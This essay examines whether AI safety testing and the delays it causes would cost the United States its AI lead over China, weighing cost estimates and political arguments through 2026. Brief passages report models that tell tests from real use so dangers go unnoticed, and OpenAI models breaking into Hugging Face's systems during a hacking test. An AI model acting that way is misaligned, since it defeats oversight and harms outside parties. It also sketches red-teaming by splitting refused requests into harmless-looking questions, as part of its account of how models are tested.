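# Can the United States pay for AI safety and stay ahead of China? The cost of safety testing and the delay it causes

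## What the dispute is about

American opponents of AI safety rules argue that safety work slows the country's AI companies and so helps China overtake them. Supporters answer that testing a leading AI model for dangers costs a tiny share of the price of training it, so the United States can pay for the tests and stay ahead.

The opponents are mostly talking about time, and the supporters mostly about money. Safety work can take a lot of one and little of the other. A company with billions of dollars can quickly hire more evaluators, but it cannot recover a month in which its best model sat unused. It can also spend heavily on safety without any delay if that work runs alongside its other work.

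Both sides want to protect the American lead, which is how many months earlier American developers reach a given level of capability than Chinese developers do. Spending on safety testing affects the lead only indirectly, by taking money away from chips or researchers. A delay can shorten it directly, though how much depends on which work has to wait.

### How a developer makes and releases a frontier model

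A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. American frontier models include models in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini series. Making one takes a great deal of compute, which means chips and the operations they perform. The computation that produces the model is called a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers can do safety work at any stage, and its cost differs by stage.

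Developers first collect and clean the data. They can remove dangerous material at this point, which takes labour but happens before the expensive chips are in use. The next stage, pretraining, is usually the largest. The model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers test partly trained versions during pretraining. These tests cost little, but stopping the run because of a bad result could cost a lot, since the chips would sit idle until the developer found another use for them.

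Later training, called post-training, turns the raw result into something people can use. Developers reward good outputs, penalise bad ones, run tests and train again until the model meets their specification. They teach a model to refuse to help with a weapon using much the same methods that teach it to write better code. Spending on safety therefore can't be cleanly separated from spending on the product at this stage, and any estimate of what safety costs depends on how the estimator divides the two.

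The developer's own staff may then start using the model, sometimes while outsiders know very little about it. Internal use matters a lot in the race with China because a model that writes code and runs experiments helps to build its successor. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do the research that produces better AI models, which then do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this is starting to happen across the industry. If a rule delays public release for a month but staff keep using the model, the company loses a month of sales while its research continues. A rule that delays internal use may also delay the next model. A waiting period is a set time after training during which a company may not use a new model to build more capable successors.

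Before release, the developer adds the other parts of the product, such as web access and filters for harmful requests, and finishes its safety tests. If the launch has to wait for the test results, each day of testing delays it by a day, unless other preparations would have taken as long anyway. Monitoring continues after release and costs money, but it no longer causes delay.

A follower can skip some of this work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation as a cheap way to gain capabilities. Because it needs a stronger model to copy from, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it can help a follower catch up even when the leader has not slowed down.

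### Five kinds of safety spending

"Safety" covers at least five things that require very different amounts of money and time, but people on both sides talk about it as a single item.

| Kind | What it covers | Cost in money | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring whether a model can or would cause serious harm | Evaluators' pay, compute for the tests | Days or weeks, if release waits for the results |
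| Safeguards | Measures that limit misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests | Staff, compute for screening requests, lost customers | Delay, if the filters are not ready when the model is |
| Alignment research | Making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend | Researchers and compute that could have gone into capabilities | None directly, unless the company holds a model back until the research succeeds |
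| Security | Protecting models from theft and keeping models under test contained | Equipment and specialist staff | Slower daily work behind stricter controls |
| Waiting | Holding back training, internal use or release so that other safety work can catch up | Late revenue, idle chips | The whole point of the measure |

The claim that AI safety is cheap began as a claim about testing. In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024), Claudia Wilson, then an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, estimated that a good set of tests before release would cost well under one percent as much as training the model. The estimate excludes the cost of fixing any problems the tests find. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He estimated the cost of testing from the budgets of two nonprofits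 that test models, then asked people inside AI companies to check the figure. They suggested a number ten times higher and said most of the cost would lie in "complexity, personnel, and delay."

That answer combines expense and delay in a single percentage of training costs and doesn't give the delay in days. A critic at the blog Strange Loop Canon objected that no organisation can isolate its evaluators from other staff, so the extra coordination slows everyone down. Alexander replied that the larger number already included this slowdown. Perhaps it did, but estimating the effect on a lead measured in months still requires knowing the delay in months.

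Under AI companies' safety policies, one kind of spending can lead to another. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that itself tests models, compares the policies of twelve AI developers. Most of the policies name capability thresholds, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon, and most specify when the company will test for them, typically during training, before release and afterwards. When a model comes close to a threshold, the policies call for tighter security and stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Testing under such a policy costs little if the model passes. If it fails, the developer may also have to take on the other four kinds of spending, including waiting, and the total can't be estimated from the price of the test.

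### What a safety test involves

Testing done before release goes by the name of pre-deployment evaluation. Wilson lists three usual techniques.

**Automated benchmarks** are sets of tasks that a computer can run and score. An evaluator might give a model several hundred questions about laboratory biology and count the correct answers. METR notes that Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of this kind, to assess the biological risks of an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once someone has written the questions, running them on the next model mostly takes compute.

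In **red-teaming**, testers act as attackers. For example, a tester might ask the model to plan a break-in to a company's network. If the model refuses, the tester splits the plan into innocent-looking questions and asks them one at a time. If the answers add up to a usable plan, the safeguards have failed. Red-teaming takes skilled people and has no clear stopping point, because a team that finds nothing in one week might find something in the next.

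**Human uplift studies** measure how much a model improves what people can do. For example, researchers could give two groups of beginners the same difficult laboratory-planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers have to recruit participants and give them time to work, and extra money can reduce the delay only to a limited extent.

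The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Wilson grants that the techniques are imperfect but replies that some view of the risk is better than none. That seems a good reason to test, but the imperfections weaken the claim that testing will stay cheap. If today's tests miss things, better ones may need more people, more access and more time.

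### How the argument reached the White House

Federal policy on frontier models began with a duty to report. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies building the most powerful models to give the government information, but not to wait for its permission. According to the law firm Brownstein, they had to disclose their training activities, who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how the model did in red-teaming. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The duty applied only above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and CIO Dive quoted a senior official who believed that no system then on the market would reach it.

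Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. On 23 January he issued a replacement, which directed advisers to identify anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, extended the search for obstacles. Among other things, it called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden, to check whether they rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

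In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials enough that the White House reversed course and backed some safety measures, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine powerful models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as an expansion of voluntary oversight that does not require licensing.

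The dispute over that order was about the length of the review period. An earlier version set it at 90 days and the final one at 30, while industry leaders had reportedly pressed for 14, according to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*. The companies were apparently more concerned about the delay than about the fee for a test.

Later that month the administration showed that it could impose a delay without a safety law. It banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that the administration had to use export control law because Congress had passed no law for this purpose.

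In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then tightened the controls on its own infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity".

In the essay published on 12 September, Amodei cited the breach and the speed of recent progress, and called for pacing: deliberately slowing the growth in capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. President Trump disagreed. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and on 14 September called the warnings "a hoax". In a post the same day, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy'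 against AI* (2026), he said there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. David Sacks, the investor behind much of the administration's AI policy, wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Trump's tone softened over the autumn. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as formal self-regulation. It commits each company to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but none of these measures sets a waiting period. IANS's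 *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a line allowing that it may later make sense to turn these measures into law.

By 9 November, Trump had told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. The Reuters story *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) adds that it remained unclear how open he was to them.

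According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei holds that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects could move ahead if they slowed further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, again rejects a stop or a pause but proposes legislation to slow the frontier. Trump and Amodei agree that the United States must not fall behind, but disagree about how much safety work it can do before it does.

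## The case that safety testing is too cheap to cost the lead

Trump and Amodei both fear that the United States will fall behind China, and Wilson and Alexander respond to that fear with cost calculations. Wilson only compares the price of a set of tests with the price of a training run. Alexander also calculates how much smaller an American model would be if its developer had to pay for the tests.

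### Wilson's estimate

In figures published on 14 November 2024, Wilson put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-deployment evaluations at around $235,000. That would have added 0.12% to the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3% to the $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. She expected the share to shrink. Forecasts at the time had training runs reaching $1 billion by 2027, and the same tests would add about 0.02% to that.

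Wilson's training figures leave out staff and the cost of running the model for customers, so the tests would take an even smaller share of a developer's total spending. She treats the $235,000 total for the tests as rough, and doesn't say how many evaluators it would pay for or how long they would work. But even if the tests cost ten times as much, they would have added 1.2% to the cost of training Gemini and 3% to the cost of training GPT-4. Wilson finds it hard to imagine rich companies slowing down over sums like these.

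The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) estimates that safety testing would add less than 0.5% to upfront training costs if only the developers of the most powerful models had to do it. The Center had a reason to want a low number, since it campaigned for ambitious laws against catastrophic AI risks until it closed in 2025 (*The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*). But even if the true cost were several times higher, testing would still be cheap compared with training.

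### Alexander's estimate

Alexander's November 2025 essay on Astral Codex Ten summarises the leading proposals: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill proposed by the policy writer Dean Ball. By his summary, the biggest developers would have to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out what their models may and may not do, and they couldn't retaliate against whistleblowers. They would also have to test whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or create biological weapons, and tell the government if they can, but nothing on his list would make them wait for permission.

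He estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research. He guessed that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. The tests would cost 0.1% of the lower figure and 0.03% of the higher one, and he used 0.1%.

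His guess for METR was low. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page of data on the nonprofit, lists an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025, which doesn't include the significant amount of free model access METR also uses. Even so, $8.2 million and $15 million add up to less than $25 million.

The tenfold increase suggested by his contacts at AI labs matters much more. It is mostly for complexity, personnel and delay, and it brings the cost to 1% of training, or $250 million on a $25 billion run. He then allowed perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, external safety audits and a way to verify where chips are, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of either.

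| Estimate | Cost of testing | Cost of training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, Gemini | $235,000 | $191 million | 0.12% |
| Wilson, GPT-4 | $235,000 | $78 million | 0.3% |
| Astral Codex Ten, money only | $25 million | $25 billion | 0.1% |
| Astral Codex Ten, with complexity, personnel and delay | $250 million | $25 billion | 1% |

Alexander's and Wilson's estimates in the table both put testing at roughly a thousandth of the cost of training, but they do not independently confirm that figure. Alexander's money-only testing bill is about a hundred times Wilson's, partly because she priced one set of tests and he priced two whole organisations for a year. The percentages are close because his training bill is also more than a hundred times hers. Neither of them started from what a developer had actually spent on testing a model.

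### From a percentage to a lead

Alexander estimated that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If both countries put the same share of it into their best model, the American model can use ten times as much compute in training. Now suppose that safety rules make training 2% more expensive and the developer's budget stays the same. The developer can afford a slightly smaller run:

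10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

So a tenfold advantage becomes a 9.8-fold one. Alexander also considers that he could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the rules added 10% to the cost of a run, the advantage would fall to about 9.1-fold. Ten such rules, added together, would double the cost and leave a fivefold advantage. He accepts that burdens this large could change the outcome of a close race, though he thinks selling China advanced chips would do far more damage.

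In one respect the sum is too hard on safety. It treats every dollar that goes to evaluators as a dollar taken from chips. A company that can raise more money, or that can't buy more chips at any price, loses hardly any compute when it hires a few dozen evaluators. (The tests do use some chips of their own.)

The calculation also assumes that compute is a good measure of how far ahead a country is. Alexander thinks it is, because a model's quality depends mainly on the compute that went into it, and because methods invented in one country soon reach the other. Chinese developers have worked hard to reduce the compute they need. Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee describes how DeepSeek designed a form of attention (the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others) that needs less compute, and how Z.ai, another Chinese lab, adopted it. If American labs don't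 gain as much from such methods, their real advantage is smaller than tenfold, but a 2% cost would still reduce it by only 2%.

### Who would pay

The proposals exempt most of the American AI industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that American bills often apply only above a high threshold of training compute, together with thresholds for compute cost or revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. A start-up that sells a scheduling tool built on someone else's model would not have to test anything under either of the newer laws.

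Opponents might reply that testing costs will keep new developers from challenging the largest ones. Wilson answers that training costs already do that. She points to Inflection AI, Adept and Character AI, three developers that larger companies had largely absorbed by 2024. A company that can afford $191 million for a training run can afford another $235,000 for tests. This argument is convincing on the price of the tests, but less so on the complexity and delay that Alexander's contacts described, since a company with one product and little cash may find it harder to wait out a delay than Google would.

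### Models and applications

Alexander divides the race into compute, models and applications. Applications are what people do with the models, such as internet search now and perhaps running factories or weapons later. He thinks the United States is far ahead in compute and therefore ahead in models. He expects China's best chance to be in applications, since it already does better at most kinds of advanced manufacturing.

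By his account, China plans to spend about ten years catching up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind American ones and try to get them into robots, drones and factories before the Americans do. The safety rules he supports apply to models, where the United States is strong, and barely affect applications.

He contrasts them with the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, a school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions would have to assess every year whether the system discriminated, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Costs like these fall on thousands of small organisations, some of which might decide not to use AI at all, and having more chips wouldn't make up for that. Alexander therefore agrees with opponents that regulation could make the United States lose the race, but he thinks they are worried about the wrong regulation.

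Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* supports much of this picture. It reports that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas), although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about that too. But it explains the strategy partly by limited access to large-scale compute and capital. The strategy could therefore change if those shortages ease.

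This part of Alexander's case is also in some tension with the rest. If China can win with models that are a year or two behind, a small loss of American lead in models hardly matters, whatever causes it. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, the lead in models could matter more than anything else, and so could a short delay. Rohit Krishnan, the critic at Strange Loop Canon, makes this objection in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, arguing that Alexander needs recursive self-improvement to be likely enough to worry about, yet not so important that speed matters. Alexander can reply that 2% is small beside a tenfold advantage even in a fast race, but this works only if the 2% figure is right.

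### Government use before release

The Center for AI Policy defines winning as leading in innovation, turning that lead into economic growth, and fielding better military technology. The cost estimates are relevant only to innovation. On growth, the Center argues that tested products would earn more trust and so attract more customers. On military technology, it argues that rules about public release don't stop the government from using a model before it is released.

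Wilson gives two examples of such partnerships. Anthropic worked with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to supply Claude to intelligence and defence agencies, and US Africa Command bought OpenAI technology from Microsoft. These deals show that agencies can buy AI from private companies, but Wilson doesn't say that either involved an unreleased model. Trump's order of June 2026 is better evidence because it concerns unreleased models.

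Wilson is right that the armed forces need not wait for a finished model if a rule delays only its public launch. Early access doesn't help if a rule delays training, because there is no model to hand over yet. If a rule stops a developer from using its own new model for research, the government may get that model on time but the next one late.

### What the argument takes for granted

Alexander's percentages work only if a company can add safety work without slowing down everyone else. Krishnan offers Facebook's legal department as a counterexample. By his count it has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, or 2.5%, but he believes it slows the business by far more than that, though Facebook presumably thinks the slowdown is worth it. When Alexander replied that his 1% already included such friction, Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but held that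 a share of costs doesn't capture how friction limits an organisation's speed. Neither has a measurement. Krishnan doesn't say how much the lawyers slow Facebook down, and Alexander's factor of ten comes from conversations with an unstated number of people.

Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years of lead. If compute grows at a steady rate, a 1% cost increase equals about 0.4% of that time (log 1.01 ÷ log 10), or roughly two to three days. The labs' 1% is supposed to include delay, so it can be right only if testing delays the next model by no more than about three days. That could well be true where tests run alongside other work and staff are already using the model, but not where research has to wait several weeks for the results.

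Delay can also be converted into cost. If a 30-day review, the length in Trump's order, shortened the lead by the full 30 days, it would do as much damage as a 10–21% rise in training costs. A review that delays only the public launch should shorten the lead by much less. But the tests would cost the same in both cases, so a government can't tell from their price which kind of rule it is writing.

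Testing will get relatively cheaper, as Wilson expects, only if the tests don't grow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they are growing, and that larger security tests use so much compute that good ones are becoming too expensive for some testers to build. Some testers also told Axios that they now get days with a model before release, down from weeks. Prices vary widely, and Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one round of 21,730 test runs across nine models at about $40,000. A frontier developer could easily pay many times that, but giving testers weeks again might be harder if the launch has to wait.

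Demands have also moved beyond the ones whose cost Alexander estimated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework whose main feature is a mandatory evaluation by CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, before a model is released. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which limits the delay. Carvao warns in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that such reviews can turn into a licensing system unless the government confines them to clearly defined, high-risk capabilities.

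Amodei's proposal for a law to slow the frontier goes further, because its purpose is delay. Alexander had considered a halt to AI progress, but set it aside because most people who discuss one want China to stop as well. He thought rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come one day, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage. He wrote that the threat from China would then be a relevant reply to people who worry about safety. Amodei made his proposal about a year after Alexander's essay, while China was still short of chips.

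## The case that safety rules would help China win

Politicians who oppose safety rules worry that the rules would slow the United States down while China kept going. Some think this would be worse than the harms the rules are meant to prevent. They rarely dispute the price of a test.

### In the words of its holders

On 21 September 2026, Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" He then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to a scholar writing in The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He hasn't ruled out all rules, though. In Ireland a week earlier, he told reporters "We can put guardrails", without naming any. He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly wrote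 that the real danger to AI safety would come from another country setting the global standard, in a post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea. If they are right, the United States doesn't have to choose between safety and speed, because staying ahead would keep it safe.

Vice President JD Vance has argued the case at more length. He told a summit of governments in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that restrictions would favour established companies (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). As an example, he said the EU's privacy law makes small firms either pay endless legal costs or risk massive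 fines, and that some simply block European users. He added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open Forward Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

Three months later, in the New York Times interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, the interviewer asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. "If we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause," he asked, and do Americans then end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI"? This is less firm than the Paris speech, because Vance can't see how one country could pause alone but never says that a pause would be wrong.

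Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, wrote in his January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where staff should remove "blockers", and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The memo covers the armed forces' own use of AI, not rules for companies. But Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release, so a rule that delays release would delay the armed forces too, unless they had arranged early access. This complicates the Center for AI Policy's claim that rules about public release needn't hold up the military.

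When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, which attacks this view, quotes both Cruz and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, who has warned that a country behind on AI will fall behind everywhere. Both parties fear losing to China, but they don't both share Cruz's conclusion about regulation.

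House Speaker Mike Johnson said in March 2026 that America would win the AI race if the government resisted "the siren song of control" and industry acted as its patriotic partner (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). After Amodei's September essay, he told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He said elsewhere that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China" (Axadle, *US Politicians Back AI Development Despite Industry Warnings*).

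Johnson also told CNN that it would be fine for the leading companies to slow down on their own, and Sacks has said much the same. This is odd if delay is the danger, because a month's delay shortens the lead equally whether a company chooses it or a law imposes it. Johnson could reply that a company can end its slowdown the day a Chinese rival catches up, while Congress might need a year to repeal a statute. That's a reasonable reply, but then the objection is to rules that are hard to undo, and a law with an expiry date might address it.

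Companies and their lobbyists have mostly used the argument against state regulation. When California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a campaign website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead. Transformer describes both campaigns. Trade groups also cited the race when they argued for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

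The patchwork argument is narrower than Vance's. A developer that has to satisfy many slightly different testing laws pays repeated legal costs for little additional safety, but a single federal law could require the same tests without the duplication. Johnson says he wants one national framework. Someone could accept everything the American Edge Project says about state laws and still support mandatory testing.

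### The argument in steps

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
2. The American lead over China is short.
3. American rules bind only American developers, so China would keep going.
4. Delay compounds, so time lost now costs more later.
5. Therefore even a modest delay is dangerous.

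The first four steps are factual claims, though most are forecasts. The fifth follows from them, but rejecting a particular rule also requires believing that falling behind China would be worse than whatever the rule would prevent, after allowing for how likely each is. Their likelihood is a question of fact, but how bad they would be is largely a question of values. People have to judge, for example, how much worse a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be than one in which an American model had helped terrorists release a pathogen. Hegseth makes this kind of judgment for the armed forces when he ranks slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and the investor Marc Andreessen makes it for everyone when he calls Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

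Amodei roughly accepts the first step. He has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. So he disagrees with Trump about the later steps and about how the harms compare.

People who make this argument disagree about the second step. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that the race was "very competitive". Trump wrote in September 2026 that the United States was "leading, by a lot, every other country", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. If Trump is right, the country has more room for safety work than he concludes.

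The third step is that China wouldn't slow down just because the United States had. Sacks complained that Biden's executive order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism* covers a speech in which Vance argued that China won't pass up the chance to use AI against its rivals. Trump went further and wrote that Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to hinder AI. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, points out that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this, and the scholar in The Conversation notes that Xi called for strong regulation in a speech in Shanghai this year. The step doesn't depend on Trump's claim, since China could have rules of its own and still not slow down in response to American ones. But the same scholar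 doubts that China would keep its pace, since Chinese developers who rely on distillation would have weaker American models to copy.

The fourth step is the hardest to make precise. A single one-month delay doesn't grow by itself, since the developer just reaches every later milestone one month late. The loss could grow if, for example, the rule applied to every model. Suppose a company needs four months to build each new model with the help of the last one, and a law adds a one-month wait each time. The company then falls another month behind its old schedule with every model. If China kept its pace, a six-month lead would be gone after six models, or two and a half years.

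Another possibility is that progress speeds up, so that a month's lead means a much larger gap in capability than it used to. Recursive self-improvement could have this effect, and the lead would matter even more if the first country to achieve it could stop others from following. But not everyone in the administration expects this to happen. One White House AI adviser has called the idea of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence) "a distraction", and officials who agree lack the best reason for thinking that every month counts.

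Even fast self-improvement by AI might not settle the race. A reader who commented on Rohit Krishnan's essay pointed out that a lab whose AI is a million times better is still only a few months ahead. If a rival's AI starts improving itself a few months later but at a faster rate, the rival eventually wins. The reader allowed for one exception, a leader that uses those months to shut others out, for instance by buying up the chips. People who fear a decisive lead are mostly afraid of this exception.

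### Krishnan's reply to Alexander

Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* is more careful than any of the speeches. Krishnan mostly agrees with Alexander's individual points, including the tenfold compute advantage and the importance of export controls, but rejects his conclusion.

His argument starts from the coordination friction he illustrated with Facebook's lawyers. He adds that the labs already spend enormous sums evaluating and monitoring their models. This point supports his opponents' case as much as his own, since a law that requires what a company already does should add little friction.

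Krishnan's next objection is that rules tend to grow. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the 11 September attacks, and the Food and Drug Administration, where he thinks sensible-sounding safeguards created an apparatus that then expanded. Alexander accepts that rules can grow this way. If Krishnan is right about how much they grow, the 1–2% is only the first year's cost. Krishnan also points out that state measures already differ widely. Washington has one about digital likenesses, California has one about disclosing training data, and Utah has one that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI. Each might be sensible alone, but companies must do separate work to comply with each. He fears an "invisible graveyard" of benefits that never arrive because of vague rules, so he wants any new rule to be highly specific and to have an obvious return.

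Those examples are weak evidence against Alexander, who was defending tests of frontier models for catastrophic dangers. He also warns against broad rules on how schools and businesses use AI. The ratchet argument is stronger, because a legislature that has passed one kind of AI law may find it easier to pass the other.

Krishnan also doubts, without offering evidence, that the brilliant 22-year-olds labs want to hire would be keen on more compliance work. The same reader replied that the strong researchers they knew generally wanted to build AGI with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic, including some who had never followed the AI safety movement. This reply is anecdotal, but it suggests that a reputation for safety can attract talent as well as repel it.

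Krishnan is more persuasive on China. Alexander relies on China's apparent choice to follow a year or two behind in models and compete in applications, which Krishnan calls an unstable assumption. Chinese officials' public statements don't always match what they are working on, and Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that he believes in superintelligence. China already leads in electric cars and solar panels, which suggests that it doesn't only follow. The Communist Party has also often moved capital very quickly, and sometimes too much of it, into whatever it decided was strategic. If China changed course, a lead that looked comfortable when Congress passed a law might not look comfortable three years later.

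Alexander had suggested that safety rules might even help the United States, for example by making American models harder to steal. Krishnan granted that safety features can improve a product, as seatbelts improve cars. But better security slows China only if Chinese progress depends on theft, and he saw no sign that it did.

He then tries to show how much the answer depends on the kind of future one expects. He picks five unknowns:

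- takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it
- how difficult alignment is
- how many companies or countries have the best models
- how much rules slow developers
- how soon China catches up

With four possible settings for each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible worlds. He asked Claude to guess how likely each one was, and he doesn't claim that the results are accurate. His decision tree, which he also made with Claude's help, is more useful:

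| Does AI start improving itself? | What else is true | What safety rules do to the race |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The race is close and rules slow developers a lot | Disaster |
| Yes | The race is close but rules barely slow anyone | Almost nothing |
| Yes | The American advantage is durable | There is time for safety work, and even six months might be fine |
| No | The best models decide the race and the tenfold compute advantage holds | Almost nothing |
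| No | The best models decide the race but China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | Applications decide the race | It depends on whether rules slow adoption |

The disaster in the first row needs three things to be true together. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. (Those odds are only an illustration, and Krishnan gives none for this row.) How much a one-in-eight chance matters depends on the stakes, which differ between the rows. Krishnan writes that "losing is forever" in a world of godlike AI, whereas in a world of gradual progress it means "we're Europe", which he doesn't think is that bad.

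The tree leaves out alignment difficulty, although it's on his list, and this omission favours speed. If alignment is easy, safety rules prevent little harm and the delay is mostly waste. If it's very hard, the winning country may lose control of what it has built, which would make winning worth little. A one-in-eight chance of losing the race forever has to be weighed against the chance that an unsafe American model causes equally permanent harm.

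Krishnan himself gives little weight to the possibility that AI will improve itself too fast for people to adjust, so he doesn't mainly expect the disaster. He thinks a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering that makes products better. He approves of red-teaming before release, whistleblower protection and more transparency, and he thinks the chip embargo is probably good. That covers much of what Alexander was defending. They mostly disagree about whether the laws would stay that modest, and how much they'd slow a company down even if they did.

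### How the race story took hold in Washington

Companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

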